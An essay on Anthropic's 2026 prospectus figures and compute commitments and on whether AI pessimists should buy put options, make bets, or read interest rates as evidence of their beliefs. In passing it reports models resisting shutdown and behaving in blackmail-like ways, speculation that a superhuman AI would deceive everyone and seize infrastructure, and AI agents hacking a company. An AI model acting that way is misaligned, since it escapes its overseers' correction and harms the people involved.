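Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports, from the company's amended prospectus of 2 November, that actual revenue was $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third. Revenue grew 47% in three months, slower than before, but another quarter of such growth would take the annual rate to about $100 billion, ten times the rate a year earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a forecaster who had bet against tenfold growth in 2026 and had considered the bet lost. After the third-quarter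 figures, the forecaster still gave himself only about a 30% chance of winning. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again.

In its prospectus, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic described itself as consistently "compute-constrained", with more demand than its computers could serve. It usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter it had to add $5 billion of short-term capacity, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts, and it named this as a main cause of a $567 million operating loss. It had made its first operating profit, $974 million, three months earlier.

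Ordering too little computing power explains only part of the loss. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* notes that the quarter also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching scheme. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion.

Amodei had said that companies in this industry make money when demand exceeds their predictions. By that account, Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit, which came about two years before the date it had given investors, is better evidence that the company had ordered too little computing. But another part of his example doesn't fit Anthropic well. Extra demand was supposed to leave less computing for research, yet Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 at most 27% of Anthropic's computing went to serving customers and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic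 could have cut research to serve more customers, but chose not to.

Suppliers also caused some of the shortage. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw it as a competitor and had been unwilling to provide all the capacity it wanted, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*.

Anthropic bought less computing than it turned out to need, but this doesn't prove that it made a mistake. A company that orders for the 25th percentile should expect to run short three times out of four. Buying short-term capacity also makes running short less costly. If emergency computers cost 50% more than long-term ones, each dollar of computing that a company is short costs it an extra 50 cents instead of $2 in lost profit. In Amodei's example, the rule then gives the 33rd percentile instead of the 67th. The shortage also reflects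 orders that Anthropic placed mostly in 2024 and 2025. Whether Amodei was too cautious in February 2026 will become clear only in 2027 and 2028.

### How much has it promised to spend?

News reports have given very different totals for Anthropic's commitments, because they refer to different dates and count different contracts.

| Total | Source of the figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $55 billion | Accounts at the end of 2025 | Minimum purchases, without equipment leases |
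| $417 billion | Prospectus, reported in autumn 2026 | Agreements with computing suppliers, lasting 1 to 20 years |
| $518 billion | Confidential draft, reported on 29 September 2026 | Deals with six partners over about a decade, including some that Anthropic can cancel |
| $895 billion | Amended prospectus of 2 November 2026 | Purchase commitments and leases up to 2045 |

The $518 billion figure is the easiest to check, because CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* lists the amounts that add up to it. They are $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for equipment leased through Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) and at least $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom deals, which Anthropic mostly can't cancel, make up 80% of the total. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's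 IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) gives $518 billion as spending for the coming year. That must be an error, because only about $70 billion of the larger $895 billion total falls due within twelve months.

UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a Fortune report, dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025. But Anthropic's minimum purchases were only $55 billion then, and its large Google and Amazon contracts began in April and May 2026. The figure probably includes deals that the company signed after that date and listed alongside its 2025 accounts. It is close to the $414 billion of mostly non-cancellable deals within the $518 billion, so the two totals may largely cover the same contracts. Anthropic had also reserved another $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity for 2028 to 2031, and the headline's $567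 billion includes the upper figure.

The total rose to $895 billion partly because the SpaceX deal grew to as much as $120.5 billion, the Microsoft and Google deals together grew by a little over $20 billion, and the new total includes about $86 billion for smaller suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda. Much of the rest of the increase seems to come from long leases. The total still excludes the reserved capacity and the AMD deal because neither has a fixed price. Including them would bring it above $1 trillion.

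Anthropic ordered much more computing once revenue had arrived. Counting only minimum purchases, its commitments grew from $55 billion to about $314 billion in nine months. Most of the money is for years after 2026, so we can't tell from these totals whether it had bought too little for that year. Option value is a reason to wait for the evidence before ordering, and the expensive short-term computing was part of the price of waiting.

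The new orders are also consistent with what Amodei told Patel. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, about a tenth of the $1 trillion a year that he had ruled out. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, it would fall $35 billion a year short of the cost of those deals. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so a single bad year would hurt it but wouldn't ruin it. That money would cover the gap for more than three years, though salaries and smaller contracts would use it up faster.

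The risk is still substantial because Anthropic's costs are much more fixed than its income. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and the company warns that many of its largest customers have no long-term contract and could stop buying, although Amodei told Patel that business customers were less fickle than consumers.

Because orders and revenue grew at similar speeds, the orders are weak evidence of what Amodei believes. The head of a company selling very popular but ordinary software would probably have bought more computers too. The research spending is stronger evidence. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. Patel had suggested a very similar use for the computers, and a company that expected AI to level off soon would have much less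 reason to devote most of its computing to it.

### OpenAI and the companies that spent more

OpenAI made the opposite choice earlier. By November 2025 it had announced more than $1 trillion of infrastructure obligations, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025). Anthropic had just announced a plan to spend $50 billion. Around the same time, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested the US government could help finance chips. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied there would be no federal bailout, and OpenAI backtracked.

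The remark matters because a company that expects the government to cover part of the loss from ordering too much has a smaller O in the stock-ordering rule. Its best order is therefore larger, even if its forecast stays the same.

By August 2026, OpenAI's revenue was growing by 18% a quarter while its losses deepened, and Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than 50% higher than OpenAI's. This was a mild version of what Amodei had feared. Investors became nervous, but OpenAI didn't go bankrupt. OpenAI's survival suggests that he exaggerated how quickly a shortfall would bankrupt a company, but it doesn't show that a company could have survived the far larger order he was discussing, $1 trillion of computers a year.

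Some of the biggest spenders had less to fear from a mistake. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, lists plans for 2026 of $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet and up to $135 billion at Meta. These companies make large profits from shopping, advertising and cloud services, so they would survive if AI revenue came late, though their shareholders would be disappointed. Being able to survive a mistake is a simpler explanation for Amazon's plans than inferring from its spending that its managers expect superhuman AI sooner than Amodei does.

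OpenAI also warned people who put money into its earlier for-profit company to think of the investment as something like a donation, because nobody could be sure what role money would play after artificial general intelligence. Raising billions with this warning is consistent with expecting such AI soon, because OpenAI needs money for chips and engineers before the AI exists, while its investors collect their returns afterwards. A company that expects money to lose its value later should be eager to sell shares now, but investors need a reason to think they will still want the money when they receive it.

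### Selling shares while warning of extinction

In the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic predicts that AI will change the economy more than industrialisation, electricity or the internet did. It also lists "existential risks to humanity" in the risk section, which takes up 80 of the draft's 261 pages according to Kiplinger's *Anthropic to Seek $2 Trillion IPO Valuation*. The same section describes models that tried to resist being shut down or behaved in ways resembling blackmail.

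An investor can accept the warning about extinction and still buy Anthropic's shares. Mowshowitz points out that the company's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. The same is true of every other investment, so the risk of extinction gives nobody a reason to choose one over another. It does give people a reason to spend their money now, or to avoid funding the company if the funding makes extinction more likely. Anthropic doesn't expect to pay a dividend in the foreseeable future, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, so buyers also have to believe in a long future with working property rights.

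The company has also signed contracts for that future. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, substantially all of its contracted spending after 2030 falls between 2031 and 2045, years after Amodei expects the country of geniuses. A lease until 2045 resembles a thirty-year pension held by someone who expects superhuman AI soon, but it is easier to defend because data centres could become more valuable than ever once such AI arrives, while a pension may be useless.

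Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, has charged that the warnings serve Anthropic's business. They could work as marketing, as Cory Doctorow suspects, and frightened governments might impose rules that only large companies can afford. Burry is accusing Anthropic of being insincere rather than inconsistent, so the arithmetic about computers can't refute him.

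The prospectus is weak evidence of sincerity, because American companies must tell investors about serious risks and may be sued if they leave one out. Lawyers would probably have included the warning whatever Amodei believed. But the document also counts against Burry's view, because if talk of extinction attracted investors, a company would feature it prominently when selling shares. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated the problem of controlling AI as fairly routine, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He thinks it played the danger down considerably.

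That suggests a different criticism, that Anthropic changes its emphasis to suit its audience. In February, Amodei justified limited orders by stressing that revenue might come late. By September, the company was telling investors that much larger orders were justified because demand would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". Seven months of extraordinary sales may well have changed his mind. If so, he should be able to say how much shorter he now thinks the diffusion lag will be, and give governments and investors the same answer.

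## Should people who fear an AI catastrophe bet against the stock market?

An investor who accepts Anthropic's warning about extinction can still buy its shares, but the economist Tyler Cowen thinks they should also bet against the stock market. He argues that most disasters would frighten investors well before killing everyone, so people who foresee one could profit while money was still useful. Hardly any of them have placed this bet, so Cowen suspects they don't really expect a disaster.

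### Cowen's challenge

In October 2024, Cowen put the challenge to effective altruists in Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory*. He listed ten replies he kept hearing and called them "first-order wrong", meaning that people gave them to dismiss the question. Some people said they had already made money on Nvidia shares, some said they didn't know when the world would end, and others asked what they would need money for if it did. Cowen had never heard anyone promise to study finance and look for a workable way to make the trade, which he found odd because effective altruists eagerly master other subjects.

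In a postscript he suggested a practical version of the trade, which was to keep buying put options with a small percentage of one's wealth. He wrote that this requires only that prices fall at some point once people recognise that doom might be coming, not that markets be right about everything. He also thought that anyone who seriously considered the trade would start to treat share prices as the market's judgement of the danger, and that prices gave essentially no support to the pessimists.

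In August 2026 he returned to the subject in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*. He suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that pay only after a large fall and keeping everything else in ordinary investments. If no disaster came, the money could be regarded as spent on a mistaken insurance policy. Anyone who knew too little about finance, he said, could ask an AI for help. If people still refused, he wrote, perhaps they sensed "deep down" that AI would have some significant downsides but wouldn't turn out so badly.

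### How a put pays and what it costs

A put option is a contract that pays its holder if a share or index falls below a set price, called the strike price. Suppose an index stands at 100 and you pay 3.6 for a one-year put with a strike price of 90. If the index ends the year at 60, the put pays 30 and you make 26.4. You break even if it ends at 86.4, and if it ends above 90, you lose only the 3.6.

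These figures are realistic. Hindustan Times' *How to hedge a bubble, AI edition* reports that in February 2026, a one-year put that limited losses on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to 10% cost 3.6% of the amount protected. At that price, $5,000 would have protected about $139,000 of shares.

Buying puts is safer than short selling, in which a trader borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. A short seller's losses have no limit if the price keeps rising. Strange Loop Canon repeats the warning, usually credited to Keynes, that markets can stay irrational longer than a trader can stay solvent. This warning applies much less to someone who buys puts with money they can spare.

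Cowen recommends puts with strike prices far below the current index, which cost less. If a one-year put with a strike price 30% below the index costs 1% of the amount protected, $5,000 covers $500,000 of shares. If the index fell by 60%, the put would pay 30% of the $500,000, or $150,000, which is thirty times its cost. The buyer breaks even on average if a crash that large has about a 3.3% chance of happening each year. The holder can also sell the put for a higher price before the year ends, as soon as other investors become frightened.

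The price of a put already reflects other investors' fears. In the autumn of 2026, Hindustan Times' *AI Investors Are Racing to Get Insurance on the Biggest Market Bet* reported strong demand for protection. One adviser said some technology workers had made so much money that they were quitting so they could hedge their shares, which some employers restrict. Trading in puts on CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out AI chips, reached a record. Some of the most popular would pay if its shares, then around $55, fell below $35 by 2028. The cost of insuring the debts of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle against default was the highest since 2021. These buyers mainly feared that AI companies would earn too little, but their demand also raises the price of protection for people with other worries.

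Even a correct prediction of a crash may not make puts profitable. Analysts at Goldman Sachs tested two strategies on the years 1996 to 2002, which included the collapse of internet shares. An investor who owned the S&P 500 and kept buying one-year puts that limited losses to 10% would have earned about the same yearly return as one who owned only the shares, with smaller swings. An investor who used one-month puts that limited losses to 4% would have done substantially worse. To expect a profit, a buyer has to think a crash is more likely, or would be deeper, than the price of puts implies.

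### People who expect a boom first

In his August post, Cowen replied to the science writer Tom Chivers, who had said that betting against shares would be a terrible idea because his median expectation was for AI to boost the economy enormously. Chivers also saw a smaller but real chance that AI would kill everyone, in which case the bet would be pointless. Cowen answered that Chivers could own shares and also buy a few put options.

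Puts would pay nothing in either of the futures that Chivers described. They pay only if people see a catastrophe coming and have time to sell. Cowen wrote that "many (most? almost all?)" bad scenarios include such a period, and the value of the trade depends on how many of them do.

*The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026) makes a similar point from experience. Most of the investment advice Matthew Yglesias has heard from people worried about AI safety was to buy. They told him to buy Nvidia, which he did, and to get a job at Anthropic for the shares, which he didn't. They believe AI will become transformative and might then kill everyone, and the first belief matters more to an investor. Yglesias argues that, in financial terms, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. He adds that it is a little embarrassing for them that their view is so hard to tell apart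 from optimism.

Cowen discounts such purchases as evidence of belief. Someone who buys shares for a completely mistaken reason can still expect a normal return, so the purchase costs them little. He says bets on a fall are what reveal people's beliefs. This is a fair reply about Nvidia shares, but less so about another investment Yglesias mentions. Some people who worry about AI recommend "out-of-the-money calls" on share indexes, contracts that pay only if the index rises well above its current level. Buyers lose everything they paid if AI turns out to be merely useful, so they are risking money on the first half of their forecast.

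In his 2024 essay "The end times portfolio is long", Gavin Leech gave a more formal defence of owning shares. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) excerpts the essay at length. In Leech's model, an investor divides money between a safe bond, an AI share and a share in another business. A chance of doom makes the future count for less, as a chance of death does in Yaari's work on saving, so the investor spends more now and invests less. But because doom would destroy bonds and shares alike, it doesn't change how they divide the money they still invest. Even a high chance of doom is therefore no reason to bet against shares.

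The result assumes that the average return and riskiness of shares stay the same over time. That fits a world where companies prosper until a sudden catastrophe. If AI instead caused several years of worsening disasters before the end, shares would do badly while people were still alive, and the split between shares and bonds would matter a great deal.

Liron Shapira, an investor who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, expects the sudden version. In *I Raised an AI Investor's P(Doom) Live On Air* (Shapira, 2026), he puts the chance of doom at 50% and describes an "Icarus curve", in which AI is the best thing that has ever happened to the economy right up until it takes over. One part of the discussion is titled "Going Long Until Doom".

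Shapira also disputes Cowen's reading of share prices. In October 2026 he argued, in Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, that someone who expects doom could still value the S&P 500 at its current price of about 20 times the next year's profits. A simple formula shows how this could work. If a company pays out all its profits, its shares are worth roughly

next year's profits ÷ (required return + yearly chance of doom − growth rate of profits).

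An investor who requires a return of 7% a year, expects no doom and expects profits to grow by 2% a year would pay 1/(0.07 − 0.02), or 20 times profits. An investor who requires the same return and sees a 5% chance of doom each year (40% over ten years), but expects profits to grow by 7% a year until then, would pay 1/(0.07 + 0.05 − 0.07), which is also 20 times profits. Share prices alone therefore can't show that investors have rejected the danger, though Shapira concedes that Cowen has a better case on interest rates.

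### Would investors notice in time?

At a conference in Berkeley, many people who feared an AI catastrophe told Cowen that it would come as a complete surprise, because a superhuman AI would deceive everyone. He replied in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) that they were predicting their own arguments would fail to persuade. If market prices never fall before the catastrophe, then no future event or further discussion will persuade even a few more investors. He asked why anyone should hold the view today if twenty more years of evidence will persuade nobody.

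Cowen used the same argument in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies*, after someone on X wrote that AIs would control all infrastructure before any humans started to worry about a takeover. Cowen pointed out that the writer was already worried. He thought it strange to foresee the danger and assume that nobody else will, even as cyberattacks multiply in public.

This is a good argument against someone who says the evidence is already overwhelming and will keep growing. But an investor can accept the evidence and still have no reason to sell. A fund manager who became convinced that there is a 20% chance of extinction would protect nobody by swapping shares for bonds. An AI powerful enough to be dangerous may also be extremely profitable. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that July, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*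 (Peck, 2026) described the prospect of an apocalypse as "surprisingly bullish" for markets.

The manager would sell only if the danger threatened profits while people were still alive. For example, AI could cripple banks or power grids, or frightened governments could shut AI companies down. Many people who fear a catastrophe are campaigning for something close to such a shutdown. If they succeeded, put options on AI companies might pay them well, and they would be able to use the money.

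Investors do sometimes react early to a predicted disaster. According to The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026), a blog post by Citrini Research briefly shook Wall Street and hurt software shares at the end of February 2026. The post described a scenario for 2028 in which AI had pushed unemployment above 10% and set off a financial crisis. The reaction supports Cowen's view that fears about AI can affect prices years ahead, although he called the post "incorrect right off the bat". But investors could work out what to sell from Citrini's predictions of lost customers and unpaid debts, which they can't do from a warning that everyone will die.

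*You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, a September 2026 article from The Economist in the Hindustan Times, separates the dangers in a similar way. Investors can already trade on the milder ones. Fear of AI hacking had helped to more than double the share price of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, in six months, to nearly 200 times its forecast profits. A bolder investor might buy credit-default swaps, which pay if a borrower defaults, on the debts of regional banks that look vulnerable to hackers. For someone who mainly fears hacking, these trades might suit the forecast better than puts on a whole index, though CrowdStrike's shares are already expensive.

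The article calls the most extreme dangers "intrinsically unhedgeable", because whoever sold the protection wouldn't survive to pay. Cowen doesn't dispute that puts would be useless on the last day, but he thinks they would have paid out long before. The same problem also makes puts less reliable protection against a slower catastrophe. If AI attacks were to close exchanges and bankrupt brokers, puts would be hardest to collect on when they were worth most.

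Cowen argues that people who think markets are bad at pricing distant and unusual risks should buy more protection, because it would be cheap. His argument works only if other investors discover their mistake while the buyer still holds the puts and can use the money.

Rohit Krishnan, who writes Strange Loop Canon, at first doubted people who said they couldn't bet on their fears, but came to partly agree with them. He thinks anyone who imagines a fairly gradual catastrophe should keep buying long-dated puts. Someone with a few million dollars could pay a bank to design an "AI Collapse Linked Note". But a person who can say neither what will happen nor when has nothing to bet on. If people believe nobody could detect the danger even an hour beforehand, he criticizes their forecast rather than their finances, because he considers that belief unfalsifiable.

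### Four paths

Suppose an investor spends $5,000 a year on the cheaper puts for five years, or $25,000 in total. Each put has a strike price 30% below the index and covers $500,000 of shares. The table shows four ways the five years could go.

| Path | Shares | Puts pay | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | Rise every year | $0 | −$25,000 |
| Boom, then sudden extinction | Rise until the end | $0 | −$25,000 |
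| Slow, visible catastrophe | Fall 60% in the fifth year | $150,000 | +$125,000 |
| AI disappointment | Fall 50% in the fifth year | $100,000 | +$75,000 |

In the boom, the puts cost more than the table suggests, because the investor could have bought shares instead. If shares rose by 20% a year, the five payments would have grown to about $45,000. The investor could probably afford this loss, since any other shares they owned would have multiplied by about 2.5.

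If extinction comes suddenly, nobody will be able to collect on put options. Cowen adds that people who bought them with savings would have died without having consumed less. That is true only if they would otherwise have left the money in the bank.

The puts pay in the slow catastrophe, and the owner has time to use the money. They also pay if AI fails financially, which has nothing to do with danger. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor known for his work on valuation, warned of "accounting and market carnage" in the worst cases, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says Trump Will ‘Pull Out All The Stops’ For AI*. He expects share prices to fall before accountants write off the failed investments. Cowen's claim that prices move early is at least as plausible for a financial disappointment as for a catastrophe.

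Three hypothetical investors disagree about AI. Anna thinks it will probably cause a boom but might kill everyone without warning. Ben expects any danger to build up in public. Carla thinks AI is harmless and overrated.

| | Boom | Sudden extinction | Slow catastrophe | Disappointment | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 30% | 3% | 7% | $11,500 |
| Ben | 50% | 5% | 30% | 15% | $60,000 |
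| Carla | 65% | 0% | 0% | 35% | $35,000 |

Ben and Carla should both expect a profit on their $25,000. Anna should expect a loss, even if she takes Cowen's advice and ignores the futures where she dies, which reduces her cost to $17,500. Anyone who judged the three by their puts would conclude that Carla fears AI and Anna doesn't.

Anna might still buy some puts. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to her after a crash, the average payout of $11,500 would be worth $23,000 to her, more than the $17,500 the puts cost. But most of that average payout comes from the chance that AI disappoints, and anyone who owns a lot of shares has the same reason to insure.

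Anna's decision wouldn't change if she thought sudden extinction was more likely. If she doubled its probability to 60% and reduced the other three probabilities in proportion, her average payout and her cost would both fall by three-sevenths. Her decision therefore depends on how she divides the remaining probability between booms and crashes. Whether people buy puts is evidence of whether they expect a slow catastrophe or a financial failure, but it is very weak evidence of whether they think AI could kill everyone.

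### Timing

Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, objected that people wouldn't know which companies to bet against or when disaster would strike, and that they might seem to need ten-year contracts. Cowen replied in his second August post that if it is hard to say which shares would fall, the danger can't be affecting the whole economy very much. He added that someone who expects calamities within ten years, and sees evidence for them accumulating, should buy some puts now even without knowing the date, and that ordinary contracts will do.

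An index put deals with the first objection, since its buyer doesn't have to pick companies. Uncertainty about the date is also less of a problem than it looks, because one $150,000 payout would cover thirty years of $5,000 annual premiums.

The speed of the fall matters more. American shares took more than two years to lose about half their value between 2000 and 2002. If shares fell by 21% a year for three years, they would also lose half their value, but none of the puts in the example would pay, because each new put would have a strike price 30% below an index that had already dropped. Longer contracts would solve this, but they cost more. Cowen's phrase "simple stuff" fairly describes buying puts, but not choosing ones that would pay in the disaster a person has in mind.

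Someone who wants protection from a gradual fall can also own fewer shares. Damodaran still holds five of the seven largest American technology companies but has put most of his new money into cash, including short-term government debt that pays 4%. He admits this has cost him profits but says it helps him sleep. An investor with more cash won't make a fortune in a crash but doesn't have to pay a premium every year.

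### Bets that pay the pessimist first

A pessimist can't collect on a bet after the world ends, so Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Cowen's, paid one in advance. In January 2017, he announced a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid him $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that doesn't share human aims has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world doesn't count as ended if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. Because Caplan paid first, Yudkowsky gets some use from the money even if he is right.

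Doubling money in thirteen years requires a return of 5.5% a year above inflation. Caplan therefore saw the deal mainly as a bet that interest rates would stay below that level. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, apart from the publicity.

Whether Yudkowsky should accept depends on what else he could do with the $100. If he could invest it at 2% above inflation, it would grow to about $129 by 2030. He would then gain on average from the bet only if he thought the chance of having to pay the $200 was below 65%, which means a chance of doom above 35%. But a person with expensive credit card debt could gain without expecting doom, by using the $100 to pay down the debt. A person who expected enormous wealth by 2030 might also accept, because $200 would matter little to them by then. Accepting the bet is therefore only weak evidence of pessimism.

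Yudkowsky warned readers not to take his bet with Caplan as a strong statement of belief. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, betting that the program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and that Donald Trump would not become president. Caplan had won every public bet he had made. Yudkowsky wanted to exploit this record by having Caplan bet on the world's survival, and he required the announcement to say so. The best-known bet on human extinction is therefore partly a joke, and its stakes were too small to matter to either man.

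Larger stakes would reveal more, but a pessimist who spends a larger advance may be unable to repay the optimist. One of Caplan's readers argued that this risk was connected to how seriously Yudkowsky took the danger.

Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that nobody else had tried to make the same bet until Greg Colburn accepted it. Colburn received $250 and will owe $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists on the same date in 2030. His terms are much worse than Yudkowsky's because he has less than four years instead of thirteen. With a 2% rate as his alternative, he would need to put the chance of doom at about 46% to break even. Accepting these terms is better evidence of pessimism than Yudkowsky's bet was, though the bet was still for only $250.

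Another commenter on the 2017 post described a bet that isolates the danger better. In 2008 he paid Yudkowsky $10 in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI without human aims and the world survives. Yudkowsky owes nothing if no such AI ever arrives, so its arrival date matters much less. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should expect to profit only if he thinks there is less than a 1% chance that such an AI will be created and the world will survive.

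Caplan has also bet with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world's yearly output, after inflation, reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half of it by the end of 2044. Otherwise he pays $1,000. He should accept if he thinks the chance of either outcome is above one in six. Output would have to grow by about 7.2% a year to quadruple in twenty years, slightly less than the growth rate Metaculus users expect five years after AGI. The bet shows that Karnofsky expects dramatic change, but someone with no fear of AI could take his side. It is also cancelled if either man dies before it is settled, so it pays nothing if humanity goes extinct.

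Pessimists could instead bet that governments will restrict AI, which would pay out in scenarios where they are more likely to survive. The prediction market Kalshi lets people bet on which American states will halt new data centres before 2028, but few people have done so.

### Who owes an explanation?

Cowen's challenge is hardest to answer for people who predict visible disasters soon. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that, in one of the next five years, AI attacks will cause share prices to fall 60%. At the price in the example, $25,000 of puts would pay them $45,000 on average from that possibility alone. If they have the money and don't buy protection, they should be able to explain why.

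People who fear an AI catastrophe may have a good reason not to buy puts. They might own no shares and have nothing to spare, or prefer to spend the $5,000 a year on preventing the attacks. They might doubt that a broker would be able to pay. Or the disaster they predict might not hurt shareholders. If share prices soared as companies replaced their workers, the Indian doctor saving for years of unemployment would need shares, not puts. Never having thought about it is a weaker excuse but a common one, since most people never buy an option, whatever they expect.

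Anna's portfolio is consistent with her forecast, but Cowen's question about persuasion still applies to her. If she thinks there will be no public warning before AI kills everyone, she should explain what evidence convinced her and why more of it won't alarm other people. A listener would learn more about her forecast from that explanation than from her investments.

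## Should people who expect transformative AI borrow instead of save, and what do interest rates show?

Put options pay only when share prices fall, so they test just one kind of forecast. Interest rates look like a broader test, because people who expect to be rich in ten years and people who expect to be dead by then both have a reason to spend now. If enough people expected either, they would save less and try to borrow more, and lenders could charge higher interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI. They first made the case in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum and were still revising the paper in June 2026.

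### The formula

The argument concerns the real interest rate, which is the rate left after subtracting expected inflation. In its simplest form,

real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth + yearly extinction risk.

Economists call this relationship the Ramsey rule. Impatience is how much less people care about next year than about this year, even if they are sure they will be alive and no richer. Growth is how fast they expect their spending to rise each year, after inflation. γ is the measure of risk aversion from the two-period model of saving.

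Suppose γ is 1 and a lender expects to spend 10% more next year. An extra dollar will then be worth about 91% as much to them as a dollar is now, so they want about 10% interest to lend one. If there is also a 2% chance that nobody will be alive to collect, they want roughly another 2%. The table adds 1% for impatience.

| Growth | Yearly extinction risk | Real rate, γ = 1 | Real rate, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
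| 2% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| 10% | 0% | 11% | 21% |
| 10% | 2% | 13% | 23% |

Chow and his co-authors define transformative AI that goes well as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. With γ at 1, the real interest rate would be 31% if people were certain of 30% growth. In the data they collected for their post, real rates never went above 5%.

Liron Shapira conceded that Tyler Cowen has a better case on interest rates than on share prices. Faster growth can offset the effect of a chance of doom on share prices, but in the formula both raise interest rates. Shapira's hypothetical investor expected profits to grow by 7% a year and saw a 5% yearly chance of doom. If everyone agreed, and expected their own spending to grow as fast as profits, safe bonds would have to pay 13% above inflation. That also weakens Shapira's defence of share prices, which assumed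 that investors would still accept a 7% return on shares.

### How much belief could a low rate hide?

The table assumes that everyone is certain about growth. Most people who expect transformative AI are not certain, and a modest probability affects long-term rates much less than certainty would.

Suppose the real interest rate would be 3% in an ordinary world, and that lenders expect repayment to be useless to them once transformative AI arrives, because they will be either dead or too rich to care. If they saw a 20% chance of it arriving before a thirty-year bond matured, they would ask for 3.8% a year. If they saw a 50% chance, they would ask for 5.4%. The same probability raises the rate on a ten-year bond more, because the extra interest has fewer years to build up. A 20% chance within ten years would raise that rate to 5.3%, and a 50% chance to 10.4%.

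A real rate of about 3% is therefore strong evidence that investors as a group don't think money is likely to become useless within ten years, but only weak evidence about whether they see a one-in-five chance of it within thirty.

### Rates and growth in the data

At the end of 2022, ten-year and thirty-year real interest rates in the United States were both 1.6%. In the autumn of 2021, Britain had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, so its buyers accepted a loss of purchasing power over half a century. In their forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets were decisively rejecting the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years.

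This inference works only if expected growth raises interest rates. Earlier research found a weak or inconsistent link. The three economists blame this partly on poor measurement, since most researchers had to guess what inflation people expected. The economists instead used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so the yield is already a real rate. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the next ten to twenty years.

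They also compared real rates with professional forecasts of growth over ten years, using a survey covering 89 countries. When forecasters expected one percentage point more growth than before, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, and by 0.53 on average. If that average held for much larger changes, growth of 10% instead of 2% would raise real rates by about 4 points, half as much as the formula predicts with γ at 1. Changes in expected growth also explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes, so in ordinary times rates moved mostly for other reasons.

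The evidence on extinction is more indirect. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people plan less for a future they don't expect to see, but the three economists found almost no research on how a threat to everyone affects interest rates.

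### Real yields in 2026

Real yields have risen a good deal since then. The average yield on ten-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds rose from 2.18% in June 2026 to 2.78% in October, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that the government sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds on 19 November at a yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002. The thirty-year real yield rose from an average of 2.66% in April to about 3.2% to 3.3% in recent Federal Reserve figures.

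If fear or hope about AI had caused the whole increase in yields since 2022, the ten-year yield would imply that investors think money is about 11 percentage points more likely to become useless within ten years than they thought before. The thirty-year yield would imply a rise of about 37 points over thirty years. Those are substantial probabilities, but the increase in yields has plenty of other explanations.

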